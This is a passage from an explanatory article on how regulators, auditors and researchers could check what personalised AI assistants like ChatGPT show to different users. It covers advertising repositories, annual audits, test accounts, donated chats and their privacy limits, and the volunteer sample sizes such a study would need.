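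The law does more to make advertising inside ChatGPT transparent. On 24 August 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements matched to the subject of the conversation to users on its free and cheapest plans in 31 markets. OpenAI will have to publish a repository of these advertisements, including the main parameters advertisers use to target particular groups. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the repository to include the hints advertisers give about which conversations suit their products, though OpenAI may argue that the duty doesn't extend that far. A teacher could then look up advertisements that never appeared in her own chats, much as the civic model is meant to allow, but the answers above those advertisements would remain private.

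### Who could check?

The same law requires an independent audit every year, though the company chooses its own auditor. It also gives approved researchers the right to request internal data to study systemic risks, including those to elections, public health and media diversity. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, but that probably won't help much with ChatGPT, because most of its answers appear only in private accounts.

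Auditors can avoid using anyone's private data by inventing the users, as Hagar did with TRACE. An employer could do the same by asking its assistant one question from test accounts with different permissions and comparing the answers. This would take little effort and could reveal, for example, that sales never hears about budget freezes. But like the avatars posing as children, invented users can reveal only the differences that someone thought to test for.

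Real conversations could reveal the others. Milano and colleagues describe the Citizen Browser Project, in which the news organisation The Markup planned to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that would record what online platforms showed them. Facebook moved to shut the project down, citing privacy. Privacy is a more serious concern for donated conversations with an assistant, whatever Facebook's motives were. Ben can agree to share his chats, but the customers whose names and complaints appear in them haven't agreed. His employer may also forbid him to share them.

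Researchers could compare an assistant's answers to different users without collecting anyone's past conversations. Volunteers could ask the assistant a set question in a new chat, with its memory switched on, and software on their own computers could report only which facts from a list appeared in the answer. The researchers would still need to know something about each volunteer, such as their sex or politics, to compare groups, and they would need many more volunteers to detect small differences. If the assistant mentioned a fact to 55% of one group and 45% of another, they would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
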